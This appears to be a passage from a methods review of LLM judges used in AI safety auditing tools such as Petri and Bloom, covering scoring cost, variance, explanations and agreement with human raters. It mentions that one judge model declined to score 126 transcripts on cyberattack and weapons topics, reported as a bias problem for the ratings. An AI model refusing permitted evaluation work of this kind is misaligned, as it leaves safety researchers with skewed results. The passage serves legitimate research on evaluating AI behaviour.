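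Petri's judge scores one transcript at a time, on all the chosen criteria together. This risks the anchoring that Stureborg and colleagues found, particularly between criteria as similar as "concerning" and "disappointing". Scoring each criterion in a separate call would reduce the risk but cost more. For a transcript of 20,000 tokens, 38 calls would process 760,000 input tokens. If the transcript came first in the prompt and the provider charged a tenth of the usual price for cached tokens, the input would cost as much as about 94,000 uncached tokens, still almost five times the cost of one call.

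**Explanations.** The judge writes a summary and justifies every score above 1 by citing numbered messages, according to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*. A researcher who doubts a score can check the cited messages, which makes factual errors easy to find, but the justification may still not reflect the judge's actual reasons for the score.

Researchers can run each scenario in Petri several times, and Petri averages the scores by default. Each run produces a new conversation, so the average smooths out variation in both the tested model's behaviour and the judge's scoring. To measure the judge's variation alone, researchers would have to score the same transcripts again, which Petri also allows.

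How many times it is worth repeating a score depends on the judge model. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) had judge models score the same transcripts five times in *Bloom*, a related Anthropic tool that measures one behaviour at a time. Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably.

**Scored examples.** The judge in Safety Research's *Scorers* has settings for the criteria, model, prompt and maximum score, but none for scored examples, so a researcher would have to write them into the prompt. Because full transcripts are long, even a few examples would make the prompt much longer.

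Bloom gives some evidence that a judge of this kind can agree with people. On 40 transcripts that the researchers had scored by hand, the Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so few transcripts, the true correlation for Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. Gupta and colleagues had also refined the prompts by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably gave those models an advantage over the other judges.

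Opus and the human raters agreed most on very low and very high scores. Their weaker agreement on scores in between matters because Bloom reports the share of transcripts that score at least 7, and a small difference in strictness can move a transcript from 6 to 7. For Petri, Meridian Labs recommends comparing models' scores under the same criteria instead of relying on absolute scores. *When No Benchmark Exists* supports this approach for at least one criterion, "concerning", which passed all the paper's checks, including one with an AUROC above 0.99, but some of the other criteria failed.

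*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) combined two judge models, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results would suggest. For one set of ratings, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored the auditor's behaviour in 893 transcripts, both at high reasoning effort, and the paper averaged their scores. Opus 5 declined to score 126 of the transcripts, mostly ones about cyberattacks or about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined only nine.

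When only one model gave a score, the researchers used that score alone. If GPT-5.6 Sol is the stricter judge, transcripts on the most dangerous topics would look worse than the rest just because Opus 5 is missing from their average. The researchers could measure any such difference on the transcripts that both models scored and subtract it before combining the results.
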